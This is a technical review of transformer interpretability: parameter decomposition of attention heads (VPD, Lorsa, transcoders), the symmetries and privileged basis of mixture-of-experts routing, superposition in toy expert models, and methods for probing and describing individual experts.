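Only some of the parts should matter on each token. A separate network estimates the importance g_c of each part at each position, from 0 to 1. Removing a part with importance 0, completely or partially, should leave the model's output unchanged, while a part with importance 1 must stay. Training tests these estimates by multiplying each part by a mask, a number between g_c and 1. The training loss has five terms.

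| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the model's output under masks chosen to do the most damage |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the model's output under random masks |
| Importance | the total importance of the parts on each token |
| Frequency | parts that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | the size of Δ |

The two reconstruction terms require the model to work when any combination of unimportant parts is missing, which is stricter than requiring it to work when all of them are missing. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score of some token and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both have to count as important.

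The stricter rule also excludes a useless decomposition in which each training example has its own part that reproduces the model's output on that example. Such a part would work alone, but not if the masks left others switched on. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced the work, reports that the adversarial masks seemed important for identifying which parts affect the output.

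The frequency term breaks up parts that do unrelated things on different tokens. Ignoring constants, it multiplies a part's total importance n by log₂(1 + n). The term is therefore about 1,530 for one part that is fully important on 200 tokens, but about 1,332 in total for two parts that are each fully important on 100 tokens.

VPD uses roughly 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 are important at each position. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders used more features whenever they had more available. The number of parts VPD uses therefore depends less on how many the researcher makes available than the number of transcoder features does.

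### Query and key parts across heads

The model stores the query matrices of a layer's six heads as one matrix, and does the same for the keys, so the u_c of a query part has six blocks, one per head. In the second attention layer, which the researchers studied most closely, no query or key part had all of its weight in one head. They call this weak evidence that the computations span heads, and look for stronger evidence in how the parts interact.

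A query part and a key part together contribute to the attention score in head h by

(x_i · v_Q) · (u_Q^h · R_τ u_K^h) · (v_K · x_j)

where R_τ is the RoPE rotation for offset τ. The middle factor can differ between heads, and it determines how strongly the pair affects attention in each one.

One pair of parts had a strong effect at short distances in several heads. The query part was important on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. If two such parts contribute nearly the same query and key vectors everywhere, their dot product depends almost entirely on the offset between tokens, so the pair can favour recent tokens regardless of the text.

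Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query parts had no distinguishable effect. This is good evidence that heads share a mechanism for attending to recent tokens. The heads might still move different information. Their OV circuits mostly seemed to read from different subspaces of the residual stream, although the evidence for this was weak.

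The same query part interacts with a key part for punctuation, newlines and some common words. In this case, one head attends to these tokens a long way back, two attend to them a few tokens back, and another attends weakly and only to very recent ones. A complete description of the pair would therefore have to include what it does in each head.

A query part for linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains" is much more concentrated, with most of its weight in head 3, some in head 5 and a negligible amount elsewhere. The part responds to most linking verbs, but it usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "it is unusual", because the part interacts with two key parts, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The query part and the key part for "it" sometimes also attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

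If we ignore small weights, we could reasonably say that head 3 produces most of this attention to "it" and "there", with a smaller contribution from head 5. But the value parts that usually accompany it are spread across heads, so the information it moves may pass through several. The decomposition includes some attention behaviours that many heads share and others that occur mostly in one or two.

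### Whether weight in a head means use of the head

Almost any learned part will have some weight in every head, because training adjusts weights by small amounts and rarely makes a whole block exactly zero. The finding that no query or key part lies entirely in one head therefore does not show how much the weight in other heads matters.

The size of a block is not a reliable measure of its effect, because multiplying a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant changes block sizes without changing the model. A large block can also have no effect. For example, if a query block is (3, 0) and the matching key block is (0, 4), their dot product at offset zero is 0. Even when the dot product is not zero, the softmax cancels any contribution that is the same for every token.

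The interaction between the two blocks is a better measure because it doesn't change when we rescale the head. Ablation is better still, but ablating the recent-token part removed its weights from all six heads at once. This shows that the heads depend on the part, but not that they use it for one purpose. To test that, a researcher could remove one block at a time and see which of the model's predictions change. If each block affected different predictions, the heads would be using a shared signal for different purposes.

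VPD's training loss can favour parts that span heads, even when the heads have different jobs. Suppose two heads both use whether the current token is a verb, one to find its subject and the other to find the previous comma. Both read the same direction v, which adds u¹ to the first head's query and u² to the second's. VPD could represent this with two parts, or with one part that writes both u¹ and u² and still has rank one. If both heads use the information on the same tokens, the importance penalty favours the single part because it counts once instead of twice.

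Sparse autoencoders can merge representations for the same reason. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer to reach the same error. They interpret this as significant evidence that representations span layers. But we would expect the same reduction if each layer had its own copy of every feature and the copies were active together, so the result doesn't distinguish one computation spread over two layers from two similar computations.

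### Units that write one direction

Multi-token transcoders and Lorsa require each unit to write only one direction. An induction head can copy many different words, so these methods have to divide it among many units. Luger and colleagues point out that induction and succession might each be easier to understand as a single behaviour.

The results from He and colleagues include likely examples of this splitting. Among the 20 Lorsa units they list for Pythia-160M, three in the same layer share the label "Abbreviations in parentheses". Others perform induction for last names, for abbreviations or in Italian. These could be distinct computations or pieces of a few broader ones. A layer with thousands of learned units may therefore perform far fewer attention computations than it has units, so the number of units doesn't show that the layer performs more computations than it has heads.

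Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size for the broader units. If some computations move a single direction and others copy large amounts of information, features with similar head loadings should form many small groups and a few large ones. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly, with no sign of two distinct types. This gives little support to the idea that a unit's natural size is rank one.

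They had earlier tried to let training choose the rank. They trained a wide attention layer to imitate the original, with a penalty for each new head of

[ N(QK) · N(OV) ]^β, with ½ < β < 1

where N is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Two independent skip-trigrams in one head would give both circuits two singular values of 1, so with β = 0.75 the penalty is 4^0.75, or about 2.8. Two separate heads would cost 1 each, so the penalty favours splitting them. An induction head that matches two directions and copies two others would also cost 2.8. Splitting it into rank-one heads would take four, one for each combination of a match and a copy, at a total cost of 4. The penalty therefore keeps that head whole.

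The layer learned some heads for skip-trigrams and some that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. The researchers suspect they hadn't found a good training setup, and think the approach could probably still work.

Rank-one QK circuits have been even harder to use. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reproduce a head's attention pattern by matching pairs of learned query and key features. They couldn't get an acceptable error with few active features, and the reconstruction relied almost entirely on about a thousand induction features, however many others were available. Luger and colleagues suspect that a sum of rank-one heads can't closely approximate every real head. If so, even the right units may be too complex to describe by one direction to look for and one to write.

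### Errors and small models

Learned units explain the original layer only as far as they reproduce what it does. In one comparison on Lorsa's design, about 11% of the variance in the layer's output remained unexplained. Lorsa and sparse autoencoders also tended to make large errors on the same tokens, so both may miss the same information. Heads leave no such error, because their outputs add up exactly to the layer's.

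VPD has a similar gap when it keeps only the parts it treats as important. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and all the parts together, without the remainder, have a loss of 2.72. Weighting each part by its importance raises the loss to 2.99, which the original model reached after 9.4% of its training. The parts VPD treats as unimportant therefore contain much of what the model learned later in training.

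The decomposition is also less robust than its training objective requires. Masks chosen to do the most damage while removing only what the decomposition had marked as unimportant produced a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after a 20-step search and 40.2 after a 320-step search. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary could combine many tiny, normally harmless effects, but they don't know how much robustness an explanation needs.

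It is also uncertain how well VPD works on larger models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that parameter decomposition has reached models with about 100 million parameters, which are much smaller than the models for which sparse autoencoders are available.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one MLP matrix in Gemma 2 2B. They showed a judge model four examples on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The judge was right 20% of the time, which is chance level, compared with 62% for the researchers' own method. VPD was a competitor to that method, and they tested it on only this one matrix, so the result doesn't cover attention matrices. In the 67-million-parameter model, VPD's parts had done about as well as features from ordinary transcoders on a similar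 test, once low importances were ignored.

Cao and colleagues' method also splits weights into rank-one parts, but it ties each part to a learned feature of the model's activations. When they applied it to the name-completion circuit, they found parts that match jobs earlier researchers had assigned to particular heads, so learned parts can confirm a head's label as well as challenge it. A part for detecting duplicate names in one layer 3 head and an induction part in one layer 5 head both fed into an inhibition mechanism in one layer 8 head.

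### Heads as a stand-in

Luger and colleagues continue to study heads because nobody yet knows what the right units of attention look like in general. They expect these units to resemble heads, perhaps with a different width or a modified nonlinearity. An arbitrary decomposition could produce units that don't correspond to how the model computes.

Some of the results from Lorsa support this view. Its predictions became much worse when it had fewer QK circuits than the layer had heads. When He and colleagues fixed all of its QK circuits to those of the original heads, so that each unit could use only one original attention pattern, the unexplained variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. This suggests that the original patterns are useful but not ideal. This small increase doesn't contradict the larger effect that Jermyn and colleagues found, because a small difference in error can correspond to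 a large difference in the number of active features.

Lorsa also trains better when its units are initialized from the original heads. Most of its units normally remain inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) divided the units into one group per original head and initialized each group from that head's QK weights and the subspaces it reads from and writes to. This sharply reduced the number of inactive units and made the predictions more accurate. The improvement shows that the boundaries between heads contain useful information about the layer, though it doesn't show that heads are the right final units.

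Heads are also practical to study because every transformer has them without further training, and researchers who examine the same model always have the same heads. Their main disadvantage is that a head may perform several functions or only part of one.

Luger and colleagues suggest testing the learned methods on a few early-layer heads that people already understand. They would expect a good decomposition to split the line-width head into three units, one for each of its behaviours, and to keep the answer-selection head, which comes later in the model, as one complex unit. Multi-token transcoders and Lorsa can't keep that head as one unit because each of their units can write only one direction.

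## Whether top-k routing makes experts a privileged basis

Experts divide a feed-forward layer much as heads divide an attention layer. Their boundaries come from the router, which selects the experts that run on each token and weights their outputs.

### From router scores to output

Let x be the vector that enters the layer at some position, and let f_1, …, f_E be the experts, each a small feed-forward network. For each expert, the router has a row of weights W_i and sometimes a bias b_i. The layer then works in four steps:

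1. The router scores every expert: s_i = W_i · x + b_i.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It applies a softmax to the selected scores to get the gates g_i, which sum to one. All other gates are zero.
4. The model runs the selected experts and outputs Σ_i g_i f_i(x).

With four experts, k = 2 and scores of (2.0, 0.5, 1.6, −1.0), the router selects experts 1 and 3 and the gates are about (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0). Experts 2 and 4 don't run, which saves computation.

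*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui et al., 2025) analyses this version. Other models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts, which gives the same gates if the model then rescales the selected gates to sum to one. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a version without the rescaling. The gates in the example would then be 0.51 and 0.34, so the scores of experts that don't run would still affect the size of the output.

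Many recent designs replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 separately, and then normalise the selected values. Some also add shared experts, which run on every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has shared experts and replaces the sigmoid with the square root of a softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps the sigmoid but has no shared experts.

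### Keeping all the experts in use

Without some correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others hardly learn anything. The standard remedy, which *Sticky Routing* (2026) uses, is to add a load-balancing term to the training loss:

E · Σ_i F_i P_i

Here F_i is the fraction of assignments in a batch that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives it. If the model uses four experts equally, the term is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert gets every token with an average probability of 0.97, the term is 3.88.

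A newer method gives each expert an adjustable bias that affects selection but not the gates. In *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), each update raises the bias of underused experts by 0.001 and lowers the bias of overused ones by the same amount, apart from a recentring step. Suppose three experts have sigmoid values of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and the second has a bias of −0.10. A top-2 router compares 0.70, 0.50 and 0.55, so it selects the first and third. Their gates are 0.56 and 0.44, computed from the original values. The second expert matched the token better than the third and was excluded only because the model had overused it in training, so a researcher could easily misread the selection.

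### Changes that leave the output the same

Reordering the experts and their router rows in the same way leaves the layer's output unchanged. So does adding the same vector c to every router row, because this adds c · x to every score, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) removes the freedom to choose c by fixing one expert's router weights at zero.

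The direction of a single router row is therefore arbitrary. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Only differences between rows matter, so Tran and colleagues subtract the average row before comparing routers. With sigmoid gates, however, adding the same vector to every row can change the gate values. Scores of 2.0 and 1.6 give gates of 0.51 and 0.49 after normalisation, and lowering both scores by 3 changes the gates to 0.58 and 0.42.

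For softmax gates with k of at least 2, Tran and colleagues prove that reordering and shifting are the only such changes to the router and the experts, under two conditions. Any two experts must differ somewhere in every region of the input space, however small. The differences between successive router rows must also be linearly independent, which is usually true when a layer has fewer experts than the residual stream has dimensions. Two different ReLU networks can fail the first condition, for instance if both output zero throughout some region.

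An example from the paper shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose x is a single number, k = 2, and the four scores are (−2x, −x, x, 2x). Experts 1 and 2 run when x is negative, and experts 3 and 4 run when it is positive. The scores (−3x, −2x, 2x, 3x) give the same selections and the same gates, but no reordering or shift turns one set of scores into the other. The two pairs of experts never run together, so the output doesn't depend on exactly how far apart the two pairs' scores are.

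The theorem also determines each expert only on tokens that the router sends to it. On any other token, the expert's output could be anything without affecting the model. If we force a token through an expert that the router would never select for it, we learn about the expert's weights but not about the model's behavior.

As with heads, anyone comparing two training runs has to match their experts first. Tran and colleagues replaced a feed-forward layer in a pretrained vision transformer with four new experts and trained several versions of them, using soft routing, in which every expert runs on every token. They matched the experts of two versions by their router rows or their internal weights, then averaged the two versions' weights and measured how well the resulting model performed. Their matching ranked between second and fifth best on average among the 24 possible ones. This suggests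 that the versions divided the work in similar ways, but they all started from the same pretrained model, so experts in models trained from scratch could be harder to match.

### Why experts can't be mixed

Suppose we replace experts 1 and 2 with two mixtures of them:

h_1 = (f_1 − f_2)/√2 and h_2 = (f_1 + f_2)/√2

With gates of (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0), the layer outputs 0.6f_1 + 0.4f_3. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gates to (0.42, 0.42, 0.4, 0), so in terms of the mixtures the same output is 0.42h_1 + 0.42h_2 + 0.4f_3. This takes three experts, but the model can run only two. If it kept the two largest gates, it would drop expert 3.

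There are two further obstacles. The new gates sum to about 1.25, which a softmax can't produce. Each mixture also needs the neurons of both original experts, so it would generally be twice as wide.

Like ReLU on neurons, top-k selection on gates sets some coordinates to zero and doesn't commute with rotation. But ReLU treats each coordinate separately, while top-k compares them. We can rescale a ReLU neuron freely, but we can't in general double an expert's output and halve its gate, because the gates must sum to one and halving one would increase the others.

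Moving a single neuron fails too. Let n(x) be the vector that a neuron adds to the output of expert 1, so that it adds g_1 n(x) to the output of the layer. If we move the neuron to another expert j, the layer's output changes by

(g_j − g_1) n(x)

On the example token, moving the neuron to expert 2 removes its contribution, because expert 2 doesn't run. Moving it to expert 3 reduces the contribution from 0.6n(x) to 0.4n(x). Multiplying the neuron's output weights by 1.5 would correct this, but would be wrong on a token where both gates are 0.5.

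A correction works on every token only if the router always selects the two experts together and their gates have a fixed ratio, or if the neuron is inactive whenever either condition fails. The ratio of two softmax gates is exp(s_1 − s_j), which is constant only if the two experts have the same router row. Training is unlikely to produce identical rows. Nearly identical rows weaken the boundary between two experts, just as similar attention patterns weaken the boundary between two heads.

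Shared experts are an exception. Two shared experts that both run on every token with a weight of 1 are equivalent to one larger expert, so we can move neurons between them freely. If the routed gates sum to one, we can also delete a neuron from the shared expert and put a copy of it in every routed expert, provided they have room. The gates on the copies that run sum to one, so the output is the same. We therefore can't tell from the model's behaviour whether a computation belongs to the shared expert or to all the routed experts together, although keeping one copy in the shared expert uses fewer neurons.

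### A basis made of functions

A basis normally consists of directions, while an expert is a function that can write in many directions. Experts are like a basis because the layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs, with the gates as coordinates. But each expert's output changes from token to token, so a gate of 0.6 gives the weight of that output but not its content. Two experts can also write along the same directions, so dividing the layer into experts doesn't divide the residual stream into separate parts.

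Each expert's neurons have their own privileged basis, as in an ordinary MLP. The gate doesn't affect this, since it multiplies all the expert's neurons by the same number. Theus and colleagues note that reordering is the only exact symmetry of neurons with the smooth activation function GELU, while ReLU neurons can also be split. A ReLU neuron with input z can become two with inputs 0.3z and 0.7z, because ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z) = ReLU(z).

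A mixture-of-experts layer therefore has privileged parts at two levels, the experts and the neurons within them. Attention differs because the coordinates inside a plain head are arbitrary. A researcher can study a single neuron within an expert knowing it is a definite part of the computation, whether or not it has a clear meaning.

### Top-1, top-k and soft routing

Fully soft routing, where every expert runs on every token and the softmax covers all the scores, can also fix the boundaries between experts. Tran and colleagues prove that reordering and a common shift are again the only general symmetries, as long as the experts are distinct and the differences between their router rows are too. Rotating soft gates doesn't work because it can make them negative. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns gates of 0.2 and 0.5 into −0.21 and 0.49.

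Top-k routing makes the boundaries between experts stronger in practice. If two soft gates are 0.13 and 0.12 on most tokens, moving a neuron from one expert to the other hardly changes the output. Under top-2 routing, one gate might be 0.5 and the other zero, so moving a neuron from the first expert to the second would remove its contribution.

| | Top-1 with a gate of 1 | Top-k with k ≥ 2 | Fully soft |
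|---|---|---|---|
| Experts that run on a token | one | k | all |
| Changes to a softmax router that preserve the output | common shift, common positive scale | common shift | common shift |
| Where the output determines an expert | only on tokens it receives | only on tokens it receives | on all tokens |
| Can a tiny change in x replace one expert with another? | yes | yes | no |

If top-1 routing applies the softmax after selecting the expert, the softmax covers a single score and the gate is always 1. The scores then affect the output only by determining which expert is selected, so multiplying them all by the same positive number changes nothing. Tran and colleagues leave top-1 out of their theorem because it has extra symmetries like this one. If the model instead applies the softmax to all the scores and uses the top expert's probability as the gate, rescaling the scores does change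 the output.

### Whether firm boundaries lead to meaningful experts

The set of tokens routed to an expert can be sharply defined and still be arbitrary. The first few mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4, for example, assign tokens to experts by applying a fixed hash function to each token's ID, rather than by learned routing. Tokens that share an expert need not have anything in common, although the expert may learn to do something useful with them.

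Load balancing can also make experts less likely to specialise in a single theme. Lasy and colleagues argue that a small batch often covers only a few subjects, while the balancing loss rewards the router for using every expert equally within that batch. If a batch is mostly code, the router has to spread code over all the experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* and DeepSeek-V4 both include a balancing term for individual sequences, which has a similar effect on even smaller pieces of text. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that measuring balance over larger batches makes it easier for experts to specialise.

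Sparse routing may also reduce superposition. An ordinary network runs all its neurons on every token, so dedicating a neuron to a rare feature wastes computation most of the time. A mixture-of-experts model can put that neuron in an expert that runs only when the neuron is likely to be useful. Features in different experts also don't interfere if those experts never run together.

### Superposition in small models with experts

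*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this idea by adding experts to the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each expert compresses a list of features into a few dimensions and then reconstructs it. A router selects k experts for each input and combines their reconstructions. The researchers use "more monosemantic" to mean that there is less superposition, not that features line up with neurons.

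In one comparison, two models each had six dimensions for 20 features. The first was dense, meaning that all of it ran on every input, and it represented ten features. The second split its dimensions evenly among three experts and ran one expert at a time, and its experts represented eight features. Both models used their dimensions about equally fully, but in the second, only features within the same expert could interfere with each other.

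A larger test used 100 features and gave every model 20 dimensions in total.

| Model | Dimensions per expert | Experts that run | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | not applicable | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and models with more experts represented fewer. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to network sparsity, the share of experts that are active. But that share stayed between 20% and 25% in the three models with experts, so this test shows an effect of dividing the same dimensions among more experts, not of activating a smaller share of them.

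It is also unclear how the measure weights the experts. It averages features per dimension over experts, weighting each expert by its use, and divides by k. The paper describes the weight both as the probability of using an expert and as its average gate. Over all the experts, the probabilities sum to k and the gates sum to one. If the calculation used gates, dividing by k would have made the scores of the last two models too low by factors of 2 and 5, but it would not have affected the models with one active expert.

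The mixture-of-experts models had less superposition, but their reconstruction loss was higher than the dense network's at every level of feature sparsity. The gap was about 0.03 to 0.08 and narrowed as the number of experts grew. Superposition may have helped the dense network keep more features, and the dense network also used four or five times as many dimensions on each input.

A second set of experiments looked for the phase changes seen in dense toy models, where a small change in how rare or important a feature is can abruptly change whether the model ignores it, gives it its own dimension or puts it in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues trained models with two or three features and experts of one or two dimensions, with one expert active per input. They trained ten models for each combination of sparsity and importance and kept the best. The dense models had sharp boundaries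 between outcomes. With several experts, these boundaries disappeared, and one expert usually specialised in the most important feature.

Each expert in these experiments was as large as the whole dense model, so adding experts also added capacity. With two features and one dimension per expert, two experts together have a dimension for each feature, while the dense model has only one dimension for both. The researchers also report that models with experts were less stable to train, which could blur a sharp boundary. The results show that these models don't reproduce the sharp pattern of dense ones, but they don't show that routing alone removes it.

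### How much depends on the starting weights

Which features an expert represented cleanly depended heavily on how the researchers initialised the router. In a model with 20 features and four experts, they gave each expert a router row that responded to a single feature. After training, each expert represented that feature cleanly and represented no others. When they assigned the five most important features to the first expert, it represented four of them cleanly, while the other three experts represented none of their less important features cleanly. When they assigned features at random, each expert cleanly represented only the most important of its assigned features.

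The researchers then trained 200 models, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. Half started from random router weights and half from routers with assigned features, which gave 1,000 experts for each method.

| | Random start | Assigned features |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with no clean feature | 461 | 335 |
| Experts with one clean feature | 387 | 382 |
| Experts with two or more | 152 | 283 |
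| Use of experts with one clean feature, over all inputs | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| Their use when that feature is active among others | 17.9% | 23.9% |
| Their use when only that feature is active | 67.2% | 100% |

A router is more likely to select an expert when the expert's clean feature is present, even if the experts start at random rather than with assigned features. But nearly half of the experts that started at random had no clean feature, and the 1,000 experts had only 706 clean features in total, although each expert had ten dimensions. When all features were equally important, the experts put all of them in superposition, and the features assigned to them at the start were only somewhat cleaner than the rest.

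Chaudhari and colleagues also show that a model with enough experts could avoid superposition entirely if only a few features were active at once. It would need one expert for each possible set of active features, which comes to about 75 million experts for 100 features with five active at a time. In models with realistic numbers of experts, many combinations of features have to share the same expert.

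### Comparing top-k with soft routing

Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, compared top-2 with fully soft routing in a language model with three layers and eight experts per layer, trained on WikiText. Each expert had 256 neurons, and the residual stream had 128 dimensions. The main text describes changing the routing while keeping the experts' weights fixed, but an appendix describes training a separate model for each kind of routing. If the appendix is right, the experiment compares what experts learn under each kind of routing, which is more relevant here.

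Liu first used Jacobians to measure how similar the experts are as functions. An expert's Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The average Jacobians of different experts had low cosine similarity under top-2 routing, but many pairs were highly similar under soft routing, which suggests that those experts had learned nearly the same function.

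In the second measurement, Liu compared the experts' inputs. For each expert, Liu weighted the model's hidden states by the expert's gates and found the subspace spanned by the five directions with the most variance. The distance between two subspaces is √(θ_1² + … + θ_5²), where the θs are the angles between them. It ranges from zero for identical subspaces to 3.51 for perpendicular ones. The average distance was 2.463 under top-2 routing and 0.480 under soft routing, equivalent to five equal angles of about 63 and 12 degrees, respectively.

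Part of the second difference follows from the method. Every expert receives every token under soft routing, so the comparison uses the same hidden states with different weights. If all the gates were always ⅛, the distance would be zero even if the eight experts computed different functions. The distance therefore measures how strongly the router separates tokens, not what the experts do with them.

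The Jacobians are better evidence about the experts themselves, but low similarity doesn't show that experts have specialised. Two large matrices with independent random entries also have a cosine similarity near zero, so experts could score low before any training. The high similarity under soft routing is more informative. It suggests that when all experts receive all tokens, training can make them redundant, and that top-k routing helps prevent this. An untrained model would be a useful baseline for both measurements.

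### From small models to large ones

Liu also measured two pretrained models with top-k routing. In Mixtral 8x7B, which runs two of eight experts, the average Jacobian similarity was between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on the layer and text. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which runs four of 60, it was at most 0.001. The average distances between input subspaces ranged from 2.06 to 2.69, so the experts received different but overlapping kinds of input. This matches the small top-2 model. But without large soft-routed models for comparison, we can't tell how much of the pattern top-k routing causes.

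The toy models with experts are further from real language models. Their features are independent of one another, their task is to reproduce the input, and their router receives every feature as a separate number. A language model's router reads the residual stream, where features may already be in superposition, and has to choose experts from imperfect readings of them. Chaudhari and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to large models.

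Some evidence from larger models supports part of the toy result. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that single neurons inside experts often identify a concept better than single neurons in dense models do. However, Lasy and colleagues find that the 20 features that best predict when an expert is selected fall into about 11 unrelated groups on average. Sparse routing may therefore make the neurons inside an expert easier to interpret without giving the whole expert a single function.

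## What individual experts respond to

In 1991, researchers proposed dividing a network into experts. Researchers have often hoped that each expert would specialise in a recognisable subject. Early studies of language models tallied which tokens the router sent to each expert. According to Lasy and colleagues, studies from 2021 and 2022 found that the degree of specialisation varied widely. In 2024, Xue and colleagues found experts in the OpenMoE models that specialised in special characters and auxiliary verbs, but no consistent pattern by topic, language or task.

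### Topics or tokens

Two later model reports disagreed about whether experts specialise by topic. *Mixtral of Experts* measured how many of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, a text collection divided by source. It found no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely. *OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* reported experts that specialise in broad domains.

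The models' designs could explain part of this. Mixtral runs two of its eight experts on each token, so an average expert processes a quarter of all tokens and can't be reserved for a subject that makes up a few percent of the text. OLMoE runs eight of 64, so an average expert processes an eighth.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, which runs four of its 32 experts for each token, the same share as OLMoE. For each expert and each of 16 sources, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 10% of the text and 15% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 1.5. A few experts had high ratios for code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1. The share of tokens an expert receives therefore can't fully explain the disagreement.

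Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, list several weaknesses of such counts. The researcher chooses the categories in advance, and they are usually much coarser than the division of labour we would expect among dozens of experts. The categories also describe whole documents, although the router selects experts for each token, and a maths problem can consist mostly of story. An expert can also run on a token and contribute very little to the layer's output.

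Token identity explains some routing, but how much depends on the model. Lasy and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which experts run and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found) into a number from 0 to 1. Classifiers that used only the current token scored 0.56 in a layer of OLMoE and 0.30 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features scored 0.74 and 0.73. Context therefore affects routing in both layers, and much more in the gpt-oss-20b layer.

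### Probing the neurons inside experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* starts with neurons instead of routing. It uses k-sparse probing, which tests how well a few neurons can identify a concept, such as whether a token is in the denominator of a fraction. For each neuron j with activation h_j, the researchers compute

a_j = | average of h_j on tokens with the concept − average of h_j on tokens without it |

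They keep the k neurons with the largest a_j and train a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron does as well as 64, the concept is concentrated in that neuron.

The researchers compared six dense models with six mixture-of-experts models at similar numbers of active parameters, meaning the parameters used for each token. They probed 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 from LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 from computer code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, half with the concept and half without. They trained probes on every layer, and on every expert in the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result.

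The mixture-of-experts models scored higher than the dense models, and the gap was largest for single neurons. OLMoE, which has about one billion active parameters, outscored a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral had the lowest scores and the sparser Qwen3-30B-A3B had some of the highest. The researchers conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

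The design favours models with experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, which gives 6,144 probes to choose from for each concept and value of k, while the dense Qwen3-4B has only 36 layers to choose from. Experts also have smaller test sets, because each expert's probe uses only the tokens that reach that expert. With balanced routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and about 78 of those would be in the test set. The best of thousands of results on such small test sets is likely to be partly luck, and this problem gets worse as routing gets sparser.

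The filter can also leave an expert with an uneven mix of tokens with and without the concept, and the description of the method doesn't mention rebalancing them. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.95. Any neuron would then appear to identify the concept, mostly because of which tokens the router sent to the expert. A fairer comparison would also probe dense layers on the filtered tokens, with the same balance and the same number of attempts.

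Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, because the probe measures only whether a concept is concentrated in a few neurons. A neuron that fires on both denominators and poetry could pass the test for denominators if few of the other tokens came from poems.

### Describing whole experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* then treats each expert as one unit. Selection by the router doesn't guarantee that an expert does much, so the researchers measured an expert's activity on a token by the length of what it adds to the residual stream:

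activity = g_i(x) · ‖E_i(x)‖

where g_i(x) is the gate and E_i(x) the expert's output. They searched two million tokens for each expert's 40 strongest examples. A language model saw 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output most favoured, and wrote one short sentence describing the expert's role. Another language model call used the sentence to judge ten further strong examples and ten strong examples from other experts in the same layer.

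Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. They covered experts from eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. The descriptions were often narrow. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes the vocabulary of role-playing games, and a Qwen expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks, and that both sides of the older debate were only partly right.

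Half of the test examples are positive, so always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67. The examples also come from text where each expert is most active. An average OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but the description covers only 40 short passages. As with neurons, a wider sample could reveal other roles.

In one failure, an expert was described as handling common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 examples contained "i.e.". The description had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.3. The expert also completed "j" to "jungle" and "An" to "Answers", and added a colon after the "D" of a file path. We could count these as several jobs, or as the single job of continuing text from its first letter or two.

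The researchers also tested whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect. They generated 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's description. Each prompt had a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should favour, such as "the" and "room" in "the elephant in the room". They then ranked the layer's experts by how much each directly raised the score of the later word.

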